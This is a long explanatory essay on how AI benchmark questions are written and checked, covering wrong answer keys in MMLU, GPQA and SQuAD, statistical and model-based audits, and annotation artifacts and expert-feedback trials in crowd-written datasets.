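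No list of accepted answers is complete, so tournaments also have a procedure for disputes. If the staff and the tournament director cannot settle a protest, both sides agree on a written summary, and outside experts rule on it without knowing which players are involved. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest a similar procedure for AI. Researchers would submit all their systems at the same time, see the questions and answers, and protest unfair rulings before anyone calculated the final scores. The organizers would need a new, smaller set of questions every year.

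They also show how much incomplete answer keys can affect a comparison. On SQuAD, the crowd-written reading test, a later version of the XLNet model scored about 98 on a measure that gives partial credit, and an earlier version scored about 94. The two researchers read 100 of the questions on which the later version did better. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially identical, in 7 the key omitted a correct alternative, and in 5 the question was bad. So about two thirds of these apparent wins did not show that the later version answered questions better. The sample is small and covers only one pair of models, but SQuAD was one of the most widely used benchmarks of its time.

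Another habit is playtesting, in which the writers answer the questions themselves. Some SQuAD questions begin "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". A person answering this would soon notice that they don't need to read the rest of the question. A person or a model can find the answer, Australia, by searching the passage for Canada and the United Kingdom and copying the third name in the list.

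### Separating strong players from weak ones

A tournament also needs questions that some contestants get right and others get wrong. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call these "Goldilocks" questions, neither too easy nor too hard. Tournament editors try to predict which questions will decide the contest, and test and polish those first. In a benchmark, a wrong answer key on a question that separates the top two systems can reverse their order, while one on a question that every system would miss anyway has little effect on the ranking. Two benchmarks with the same number of wrong keys can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

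Quizbowl, the school and college competition, goes further and separates players by knowledge within each question. The writer puts obscure clues first and well-known ones last, and a player can interrupt at any point. A correct answer earns points, while a wrong one loses points and leaves the question to the other team. An early clue in the question about Gregory House mentions the actor who plays his father, which only devoted viewers would know. The last clue calls him the misanthropic main character of a Fox medical drama, which is enough for almost anyone who has seen the show. How early a player answers therefore shows how much they know, whereas a four-option item records only whether the answer was right.

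Quiz writers can also learn to exploit patterns in how models answer. One writer who worked with researchers wrote a question whose answer was the Japanese writer Ryūnosuke Akutagawa. It described a narrator in his story *Cogwheels* who opens *Crime and Punishment* and finds that it has turned into *The Brothers Karamazov*. When the best system reached the words "this author opens *Crime and Punishment*", it confidently answered Dostoyevsky.

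The paper argues mostly by analogy and example. It does not describe a trial in which quiz writers and crowd workers wrote questions for the same benchmark, so it cannot show how much practice improves the questions. Some of the habits it recommends, such as playtesting and hearing protests, could also improve questions that other people wrote.

A common objection is that a test made only of polished questions is unrealistic, because ordinary people ask vague ones. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger agree that systems must cope with vague questions, but argue that a benchmark should reward a system for noticing the ambiguity, for example by asking what the user meant, rather than for happening to share the assumptions behind the answer key.

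### Exam questions compared with crowd-written ones

The audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by Balepur and colleagues provides more recent evidence for the argument from craft. They used language models to check up to 1,000 items per benchmark against the 19 item-writing rules. Items from student exams broke fewer rules than items written by crowd workers or software. Education researchers consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and in seven of the twelve benchmarks more than 90% of the items appeared to do so. Among the benchmarks not drawn from exams, SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with the help of a language model, had the fewest writing flaws.

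These flaws can change how models rank. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items that broke two or more rules, some of the ten models they tested moved up or down by as many as two places. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less.

The comparison between exams and other sources is still imperfect. The exam-based benchmarks cover different subjects from the crowd-written ones, which may explain some of the difference. The rules were also designed for student exams, so people who write such exams are more likely to follow them. The models that checked the questions agreed only moderately with human reviewers. One clear disadvantage of exam questions is that they appeared online more often, for example on flashcard sites, so models may have seen them during training.

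The same audit shows how hard it is to write good wrong options. In MMLU-Pro, which has extra model-written distractors, 17% of items had implausible distractors, up from 7% in MMLU, and 22% had a supposedly wrong option that was actually right, up from 10%. A good distractor has to be tempting but definitely wrong, so its author needs enough subject knowledge to rule it out and some idea of the mistakes people make.

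### Few writers with different knowledge

The most practical objection to expert authorship is that there are too few experts. They usually have good jobs and do not need extra income. GPQA reports having to rely partly on specialists' interest in AI evaluation, even though it paid high rates. Acharya and colleagues note that their method takes so much of a specialist's time that a set of thousands of questions would need some automation.

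When only a few people write a benchmark, their tastes determine what it covers. A physicist who enjoys quantum computing will write about quantum computing, even if far more physicists work on materials. Quizbowl editors balance the topics in a set, but even they have to decide what the right balance is. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger concede that the trivia community does not understand what real users want to know.

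GPQA's rules may have narrowed the choice further, because they favor questions that outsiders cannot answer with a search engine. A writer can meet that requirement with a demanding chain of reasoning or an obscure fact. From the New World argues that GPQA mainly tests a model's ability to retrieve information rather than to reason.

Specialists also know different things, even within the same subfield, so their disagreements are hard to interpret. A validator who rejects the answer key may have found a mistake or may not know the topic. A sound question that only its writer can answer will usually fail a rule that requires two colleagues to agree, so the diamond subset probably leans toward knowledge that specialists share. Dropping the rule would let in more specialized questions, but for many of them the writer's word would be the only evidence that the answer is right.

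## The case that checking matters more than who writes

Some researchers think a benchmark's quality depends more on checking than on who writes the questions, because every kind of author makes mistakes. Specialists wrote GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and later reviewers still disputed answer keys in both. In these researchers' view, other people should solve each question without seeing the key, the writer should revise the question, and someone should audit the set again after publication. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) write that "benchmark quality cannot be assumed based on domain expertise alone" and that researchers have to infer it from how test-takers answer.

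### What a second opinion is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much checking can achieve. Suppose that 26% of a set of new questions have wrong keys, roughly the rate of unresolved disagreement in GPQA. A validator solves each question without seeing the key and accepts the question if the two answers match. Suppose this happens for 10% of the wrong keys, because validators sometimes guess or repeat the writer's mistake, and for 85% of the right ones, because validators also get sound questions wrong. After one check, the share of wrong keys among the accepted questions is

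0.26 × 0.10 / (0.26 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.85) = 0.026 / 0.655, or about 4%.

The table follows 1,000 questions through one check and then through two.

| Check | Wrong keys left | Right keys left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 740 | 26% |
| One validator accepts | 26 | 629 | 4.0% |
| Two independent validators accept | 3 | 535 | 0.5% |
| Two accept, but the second accepts half of the wrong keys that the first accepted | 13 | 535 | 2.4% |

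Replacing the writers with people who make half as many mistakes would leave 13% of the keys wrong, so in this example a single check helps more than a much better author. But two validators also throw out 205 sound questions, and a project that pays specialists to write questions will want to save some of these through revision.

The 0.5% figure relies on multiplying 10% by 10%, which is correct only if the second validator is no more likely to make a mistake when the first has made the same one. This is mostly true of arithmetic slips, but validators can share a misconception. Truong and colleagues found that many keys in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, treat depreciation and percentage growth as linear when they are exponential. Validators who learned the same shortcut at school will all arrive at the keyed answer. If the second validator accepts half of the wrong keys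 that got past the first, rather than 10%, about five times as many remain. A third validator with the same schooling would add little, but someone with different training, or a computer simulation of the problem, might add more.

The calculation also assumes that the validator can answer the question. A validator who can only guess accepts right and wrong answer keys equally often, about one time in four on a four-option question, so the accepted questions are no better than the original ones. A validator of graduate chemistry questions needs much the same knowledge as their writer. Checking therefore still requires experts, although it may be a better use of their time than writing.

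### Two audits of MMLU

MMLU suits this argument because some people wrote its questions and others collected them. Students collected the 15,908 questions for Hendrycks and colleagues from practice exams, undergraduate courses and material for readers of Oxford University Press books, among other sources. Lecturers and professional exam writers probably wrote many of them. In *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a discussion of early error reports, one commenter guessed that 1–2% of MMLU's labels were wrong, compared with roughly 10% for multiple-choice sets collected on Mechanical Turk.

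*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes a review in which 14 experts re-examined 100 random questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the answer key listed that option. They traced questions to their sources where they could. The resulting set, MMLU-Redux, contains 5,700 questions, more than 9% of which had some fault. Adjusting for the size of each subject gave an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. This is well above the commenter's guess, but it includes unclear questions whose keys may be right.

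In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Many of the faults there and in other subjects seem to have come from copying. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and in the copy part of the question became option A and option D was lost. In other cases, cutting five options to four removed the correct one. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing. A better author could not have prevented these errors, but a competent person answering the questions would probably have noticed them.

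Other faults are harder to agree on. When three reviewers checked the same questions for errors, their agreement (kappa) was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The error rates for virology and human sexuality are therefore less certain. The effect of errors on rankings is easy to exaggerate. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to a tie for first when only the sound virology questions were counted, but it had trailed the leaders by only three points on 100 questions.

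Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to decide which answer keys to check, in a study released on December 1, 2026 and described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer but the key gave a different one.

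The method works because models that make unrelated errors would rarely all choose the same wrong option. If all 12 models had chosen at random among the three options that the key counts as wrong, they would have all agreed about once in 177,000 tries. Unanimous disagreement with the key therefore needs a common cause, and one obvious candidate is that the models are right. Yue and Vance concluded that 63 of the 69 keys were wrong and left the other six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63 cases. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose a different option from both the models and the key.

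One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports and doesn't change US production.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new. But the 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models were unanimous against only those 34, so the method missed 51 (60%). It misses an error if even one model dissents. If each of 12 models independently gave the right answer 95% of the time, all 12 would do so only 54% of the time. A model that had memorized the wrong key would also break the unanimity. Checking for agreement among models finds some wrong keys with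 little effort, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a key is right.

### Finding bad questions in the pattern of answers

Statistical methods can flag questions for review without unanimity. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarizing a model's performance in one total score. If that is reasonable, models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other question correctly. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right will correlate negatively with the rest, so they place it near the top of a list for human review.

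Reviewers read the 50 questions that the method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks, with two licensed medical professionals covering the medical ones. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of these questions had real flaws. For comparison, an earlier revision of GSM8K had found 88 faulty questions among 997, so a person reading at random would find about one in eleven. The method also led a reviewer to 16 faulty GSM8K questions that the earlier revision had missed.

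Sometimes the fault was in the scoring. For a GSM8K question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the scoring program accepted $7 but rejected $7.00, even though prices in the question have two decimals. Neither the question's writer nor anyone checking the answer key could have caught this without looking at how the program marked real answers.

A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a skill the other questions do not. Because many models share training data and designs, a hundred models provide less information than a hundred people would. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

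Land and Bikel built their audit on a four-parameter version of item response theory that dates from 1981. The three-parameter formula assumes that a sufficiently able model will almost certainly choose the keyed answer. The fourth parameter, d, replaces that certainty with a ceiling:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They added a comparison of two fits for each item, one with d = 1 and one with d = 0. With d = 1, the chance of matching the key rises with ability toward 100%. With d = 0, it starts at the guessing level and falls toward zero. If the second curve fits better, the item is flagged as suspect. Most of the information seems to come from the strongest models. When items were ranked by how many of the top ten models answered differently from the key, 91.5% of the first 200 were mislabeled, compared with 95% for the full method. Ranking by the same count across all 114 models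 gave 73.5%.

For a small exam, an even simpler rule may be enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took 73 questions from three statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam. Other questions that models nearly always missed were simply difficult, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

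In these studies, people or a language model decided which flagged keys were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) instead checked the flags against answers that people had already given. It used questions about images, each answered by ten people, and counted the official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all the questions, but for 53% of those that every model failed. A question that every model fails is thus much more likely than usual to have a doubtful key.

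How much a correction matters depends on how the benchmark is used. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys of medical exam questions. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised the accuracy of all 12 tested models by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged. By contrast, Truong and colleagues report that revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. When models can answer nearly all the sound questions, flawed questions have more influence on the ranking.

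### When the model corrects the expert

Leading physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems from their own areas to *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), and checking still changed the answers. Many changed some parameters of a calculation they had recently published, so that the answer was new but they could obtain it with their existing methods. One problem moves a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original researchers about a day.

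OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own code, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Its score was lower at first, but when the organizers reviewed its apparent mistakes with the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in several of the physicists' solutions. In all of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

This is strong evidence that expertise alone does not guarantee a correct answer key, even when the question comes from the expert's own research. It also suggests that checking has become much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost less than $3 per problem on average, whereas most of the nearly $200 spent on each GPQA question went to validation.

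However, only a disagreement prompted a second look, so nobody would have noticed if the model and the physicist had made the same mistake. This is less likely than on a multiple-choice test because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, and separate mistakes will rarely produce the same number. But the model and the physicist could still both rely on the same faulty formula in the literature. Some contributors also used AI to help solve their own problems, which makes the two solutions less independent.

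### Agreement as a ceiling

If some answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. Let s be the share of sound questions, k the share of those that the model answers correctly, and m the share of flawed questions on which it matches the key. Its score is sk + (1 − s)m. With s = 0.74, a model that answers every sound question correctly and never matches a flawed key scores 74%. To score 90%, a model must match the key on at least 62% of the flawed questions.

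GPQA's lead author proposed reading scores this way, using the rate of expert agreement to estimate s. Below the ceiling, a gain probably reflects greater scientific knowledge, as long as models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the flawed keys. Above it, gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting the writers' mistakes. So a benchmark with many errors can still compare weaker models, but it loses its usefulness for comparing the strongest ones.

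A model that scores above the ceiling may infer the intended answer despite poor wording, share the writer's misconception, or have been trained on the answer key. Gema and colleagues suspected memorization when models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones. Land and Bikel found an outlier among reward models, which are trained to rate other models' answers. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data, 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Researchers cannot tell which from the model's answers alone.

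Flawed marking can raise scores too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks extracted automatically from the history of real software projects. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have been passable. Some broken tasks had tests that were too strict and rejected correct solutions, but others had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

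The expert agreement rate can also set the ceiling too low, because experts make mistakes on sound questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and expert accuracy at 65%, but the 65% comes from GPQA's questions before the diamond subset was selected. LabIndex, a website that compiles benchmark results, gives expert accuracy on the diamond subset as 81.3%. The selection rule admitted questions that one validator had missed through a clear mistake, so the remaining 18.7% largely reflects human error, and 81.3% is also too low a ceiling.

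LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that about 8% of the diamond questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. A model that scores 96.3% misses only about seven questions, so it would have to match the key on at least about half of the invalid ones. Either the estimate is too high, or many of these questions still have a recognizable intended answer. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because the scores are no longer informative.

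### Mistakes that models share

The main objection to using models as checkers is that they can all be wrong in the same way. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 questions about images. When two of them were both wrong according to the answer key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the questions, so that the two answers came from different items, reduced this to 26–27%. Some of the agreement comes from errors in the key, which make two correct answers look like the same mistake, and some comes from well-written distractors. But models also learn from much of the same text, and *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) argues that polling them fails as a test of truth because this shared training data makes their errors correlated.

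The danger grows with the difficulty of the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers from AI agreed. The unanimous answer differed from the key on 13.4% of these questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and on 79.0% in the much harder MedXpertQA. Unanimity was less common on MedXpertQA, at 29% of the questions, but if the models had been right each time, nearly a quarter of the benchmark's keys would have to be wrong, which is possible but unlikely. The 12 models that exposed MMLU's errors were answering questions that are now easy for leading models, so the same unanimity on a research-level exam would deserve less trust.

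Further questioning helps somewhat. When the researchers showed the models retrieved evidence against their unanimous answer, the models abandoned wrong answers 14.0–26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3–5.5% of the time, so most of the shared mistakes remained.

A second model is not a fully independent judge either. *From Small to Large* found 94 questions that all 12 models missed and on which at least eight chose the same answer. The auditing model, which had not seen their answers, faulted the question or its answer key in 59 of them. All 59 may be flawed, or the auditor may have faulted some of them because it had learned the same errors as the other models. The researchers released the flagged questions so that clinicians could review them. People can also notice faults that models overlook. In OpenAI's audit, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249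 tasks broken, while agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken.

### Sound but trivial questions

Another objection is that checking can make a question correct without making it worth asking. In one question from ThaiExam, a collection of Thai exam questions, the model must count the nouns in a sentence. There are seven, but scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three, so none of the options was correct. Restoring the numeral corrects the question but doesn't make counting nouns a better test of how well a model understands Thai.

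Deciding what is worth asking still takes judgment about the field. Chandra and colleagues observed that AI agents asked to invent physics problems focus on details that a human might find uninteresting, although the researchers had not measured this and other physicists may have had different experiences. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro rather than try to rescue it by removing the broken tasks, and called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers would write specifically to test models.

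## Surface clues in crowd-written questions and what expert guidance changes

A surface clue is a word or sentence length that goes with one answer much more often than with the others, so it shows up only across many items. Checking the answer key does not remove such clues, because an item can contain one and still have exactly one right answer. The best-known example is SNLI, whose crowd workers wrote a true, a possibly true and a false sentence for each photo caption.

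### How writers leave clues

One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, a worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. For the sentence that might be true, the worker wrote that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the false one, the worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of the sticks.

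A worker who is paid by the task and writes hundreds of sentences about captions will soon reuse whatever worked last time. An easy way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, for example by turning a woman and two men into "three people". Adding a motive gives a sentence that might be true, and adding "not" gives a false one. Each sentence is fine on its own, but once many workers use these shortcuts, a model can guess that a sentence with "not" in it is false without seeing the caption.

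In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple program that considers only which words and pairs of neighboring words a text contains, to predict the label from the worker's sentence alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with texts from many genres, it was right on 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

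Words such as "nobody" and "never" were typical of false sentences. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Length was another clue, since sentences that might be true tended to be long and definitely true ones short, perhaps because workers made the short ones by deleting words from the caption. Even the most telling words were fairly rare, so the program's success came from many weak clues.

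The researchers who designed SNLI probably added to the problem with the sample answers in their instructions. Their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of true sentences. Their example of a sentence that might be true had puppies running to catch a stick, and statements of purpose became typical of that category. Experts can therefore add clues as well as remove them, since thousands of workers may copy one example.

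Gururangan and colleagues then split SNLI's test items into those fastText had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of three stronger models, which saw both the caption and the sentence, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the items fastText had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The lower figure is not an exact measure of the model's ability, because some items are easy for legitimate reasons. For example, "animal" does follow from "dog", and using that relation takes some understanding.

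Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem either. If researchers remove every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence belongs to one of the other two groups.

Other inference datasets contain surface clues like those in SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten datasets in which models that saw only the second sentence did better on six than always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers were still leaving clues a few years later, when Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had them write sentences that did or did not follow from a passage. A model that saw the sentences without the passages was right 75.4% of the time, while always guessing the more common label would have been right 58.5% of the time. Models that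 see only the second sentence do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose writers tried to fool a live model.

### Habits of individual writers

A few people often write most of a crowdsourced dataset, so a model can also learn their personal writing habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018, on OpenBookQA (84 writers), CommonsenseQA (132 writers) and MultiNLI (380 writers).

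In the first experiment, adding a code for the writer to every item raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was small enough that it could have been chance. Knowing who wrote a science question should help someone answer it only if that writer's right answers differ from their wrong ones in some regular way.

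BERT could also recognize prolific writers from their text. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8 (1 means no misses and no false alarms). For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. In MultiNLI, where the work was spread over more people, the scores were below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then trained BERT on everyone's questions except those of five minor contributors, and tested it on theirs. They did this for five different groups. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than in a random split of the same size. Each group had written at most about 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but all five drops were large. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

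To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers held out the questions of each dataset's five most productive writers, one writer at a time, and then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. This suggests that BERT was learning how each person writes, since such a gain would be surprising if the questions were merely hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, so its writers' questions differed mostly in difficulty.

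The researchers recommend that different people write the training and test questions. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, which gives models less chance to learn a writer's habits unless the test questions have leaked. But the problem comes from having few writers rather than from their lack of expertise, so a benchmark written by a dozen professors could also have it, and would be more prone to it than a crowd-written one with hundreds of contributors.

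### A randomized trial of expert feedback

Nangia and colleagues ran a trial on Mechanical Turk to test whether hurried writers leave fewer clues when they are taught to write better questions. Workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 98% and a location in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and collected about 1,500 questions from each. Everyone had the same basic task of writing two four-option questions about a passage.

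The baseline group received written instructions with examples of good and bad questions. The instructions called for wrong options that would seem plausible to a careless reader, and for options that repeated little of the passage's wording. A second group also had to write a short explanation of the reasoning each question required.

The remaining two groups went through a longer process:

1. Workers took a tutorial with two quizzes. They compared pairs of questions and chose the one that was less ambiguous, more difficult, more creative or better supplied with tempting wrong options. They saw the right answers after the first quiz but not after the second, which counted toward their result.
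2. They wrote questions about two passages, and three experts, who were language researchers, graded them on the same qualities. The top 60% of workers could continue, provided their questions were answerable and unambiguous.
3. Three practice rounds followed, with 400 to 500 questions in each. After every round, graders scored the work and the top 80% of workers qualified for the next.
4. Those who qualified received a bonus and a message comparing their scores for difficulty and creativity with the average. It listed their best and worst questions and any that graders had found ambiguous.
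5. The workers who were left wrote the final set.

In the expert-feedback group, experts graded all three practice rounds, spending about 30 minutes per worker on each round. In the crowd-feedback group, experts graded only the first round. The best fifth of the workers then became graders, and five of them scored each question in the later rounds.

The researchers compared human accuracy with that of two models. RoBERTa was trained on the Chinese school exams in RACE, and UnifiedQA, the stronger model, was trained on 15 question-answering datasets. The table gives the gap between human and model accuracy in percentage points, first for every item in a sample that ten people answered, then for the items on which the annotators were unanimous.

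| Group | RoBERTa, all sampled items | RoBERTa, unanimous items | UnifiedQA, all sampled items | UnifiedQA, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Written explanations | 8.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | 12.2 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

On the unanimous items, expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Crowd feedback widened it for RoBERTa but narrowed it for UnifiedQA. Asking for explanations did not help, perhaps because many were repetitive. The researchers checked a sample of 100 and found that about half were duplicates or near-duplicates, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question".

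The crowd graders may have been less useful because they agreed less than the experts did on what makes a good question. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 among the experts and 0.33 among the crowd graders. When scores depend heavily on who does the grading, workers learn little from them, and the wrong people may qualify for the next round. Crowd grading also cost more than expert feedback, at $5 per finished question.

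Nangia and colleagues also tested the trial's items for surface clues by training RoBERTa on the passage and the four options, without the question. The model chose the keyed answer for 69.9% of the baseline items, 57.7% of the crowd-feedback items and 52.0% of the expert-feedback items, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

General difficulty explains only a small part of this difference. When RoBERTa was also given the question, it scored 87.9% on the baseline items and 82.8% on the expert-feedback items. Hiding the question therefore lowered its score by 18 points on the baseline items and 31 points on the expert-feedback items, so the expert-feedback items depended more on the question.

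Other clues remained. When given only the options, RoBERTa scored 34.9% on the baseline items and 35.7% on the expert-feedback items. The right option still tended to be longer than the wrong ones, and a rule based only on length would have scored about 34% on both sets. Graders looked at whether the wrong options were tempting, but their scoring sheet did not include a comparison of the options' lengths.

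### Other explanations for the result

Because crowd workers wrote every item, the trial shows what happened when experts coached and selected them, not how well experts write questions themselves.

The effects of coaching are also hard to separate from those of selection. Only a fifth of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so at most 30 people wrote each of the feedback groups' final sets. The baseline group went through no such selection. Repeatedly picking the best writers would probably have produced harder questions even if nobody learned anything from the feedback. The bonuses for qualifying, which rose from $5 to $10 over the three practice rounds, may also have kept the best workers interested. A group that went through the same selection without feedback would have helped to separate these effects.

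The comparison between expert and crowd feedback avoids this problem because both groups had a tutorial, practice rounds and selection. Its weakness is that experts also graded the crowd-feedback group's tutorial questions and first practice round, so the trial compared continued expert grading with expert grading that stopped early. In the crowd-feedback group, question difficulty, as estimated by item response theory, rose most between the first and second practice rounds, just after experts had graded their work. This supports using experts and suggests that a process run entirely by crowd workers might have done worse.

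Answer length is another possible explanation. Options averaged 3.7 words in the baseline set, 6.9 with crowd feedback and 9.1 with expert feedback. Short options often came straight from the passage, so a model could find one by matching words. Longer options tended to rephrase the passage, which makes matching harder. The feedback may have worked by getting writers to produce these longer, rephrased options. If so, telling writers to use full sentences in their own words might have achieved much of the same effect at almost no cost, but the trial had no group that tested this.

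Agreement among validators fell as the questions became harder for models. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 on the baseline items, 0.71 on the crowd-feedback items and 0.67 on the expert-feedback items. People scored 95.9% on the baseline sample and 92.8% on the expert-feedback sample. Nangia and colleagues think the harder questions were subtler and led people to make more mistakes, but some may also have been more ambiguous.

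Across all the sampled items, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by about as much as human accuracy did, from 92.5% on the baseline items to 89.8% with expert feedback. The gap between human and model accuracy was 3.3 points for the baseline and 3.0 for expert feedback, so expert feedback did not widen it. The main result, a wider gap with expert feedback, appears only after removing items on which people disagreed. That step is reasonable, but it removed 42% of the expert-feedback items and only 29% of the baseline items, so the two sets being compared were not filtered to the same degree.

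The error counts are also small, with UnifiedQA missing about 20 of the 271 unanimous expert-feedback items and about 13 of the 340 baseline items. A few more or fewer errors would noticeably change the result, and questions by the same writer are not fully independent. The finding for RoBERTa is more secure because its gap was wider with expert feedback whether or not the disputed items were included. But both models are much weaker than today's best models, so the trial is a poor guide to whether expert feedback would produce questions that challenge those.

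Two more results suggest that task design may matter as much as feedback. The expert-feedback items were harder than the baseline items but easier than those in QuAIL and CosmosQA, two other crowd-written reading datasets whose creators had asked workers for particular types of question, such as questions about causes or the order of events. The texts also differed, which may explain some of the gap in difficulty. Generic questions such as "Which of the following is true?" made up 15% of the expert-feedback questions, compared with 3% at baseline, so the added difficulty seems to have come more from the answer options than from original questions.

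### Linguists who banned words between rounds

Parrish and colleagues tried more targeted guidance, in which linguists banned telltale words and changed other instructions after every round. The study used the same task as SNLI and MultiNLI, with short texts from the magazine *Slate*.

Parrish and colleagues divided the workers in the trial into three groups, matched on the quality of their work in an entry test. The 37 workers in the baseline group had contact with the linguists only for ordinary administration. The 30 in the second group received updated rules after each round. The 32 in the third received the same rules and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. Each group wrote about 3,500 examples in each of five week-long rounds, and other workers from the same group checked 500 of them.

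To decide which words to ban, the linguists used pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a third of all sentences are definitely incorrect and 2% of all sentences contain "never". If the two were unrelated, about 0.67% of sentences would have both properties. If 1.8% do, that is 2.7 times as many, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.7, or about 1. A PMI of 0 would mean the word gives no clue to the label.

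By the last round, workers could not use "no", "never", "only" or "always", among other words, in a definitely incorrect sentence. They also could not use "some", "there" or "people" in a definitely correct sentence, or "many", "often" or "will" in a sentence that might be correct.

The rules also included optional challenges, which paid an extra 5 to 10 cents each. One was to use none of the nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in the text. Another was to rely on background knowledge, for example that Britain and America are on opposite sides of an ocean. Workers without the chatroom attempted 28.6% of the challenges, and those with it attempted 21.2%. More than half of the workers later said they would have tried more challenges for better pay.

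One text in the final round said that these were tough times for reviewers. For the definitely correct sentence, a baseline worker wrote that reviewers were going through difficult times. A worker in the chatroom group wrote that reviewers had "seen better days", an idiom a model would need to know. Not every guided example was harder, though, and some baseline workers wrote complicated sentences without encouragement.

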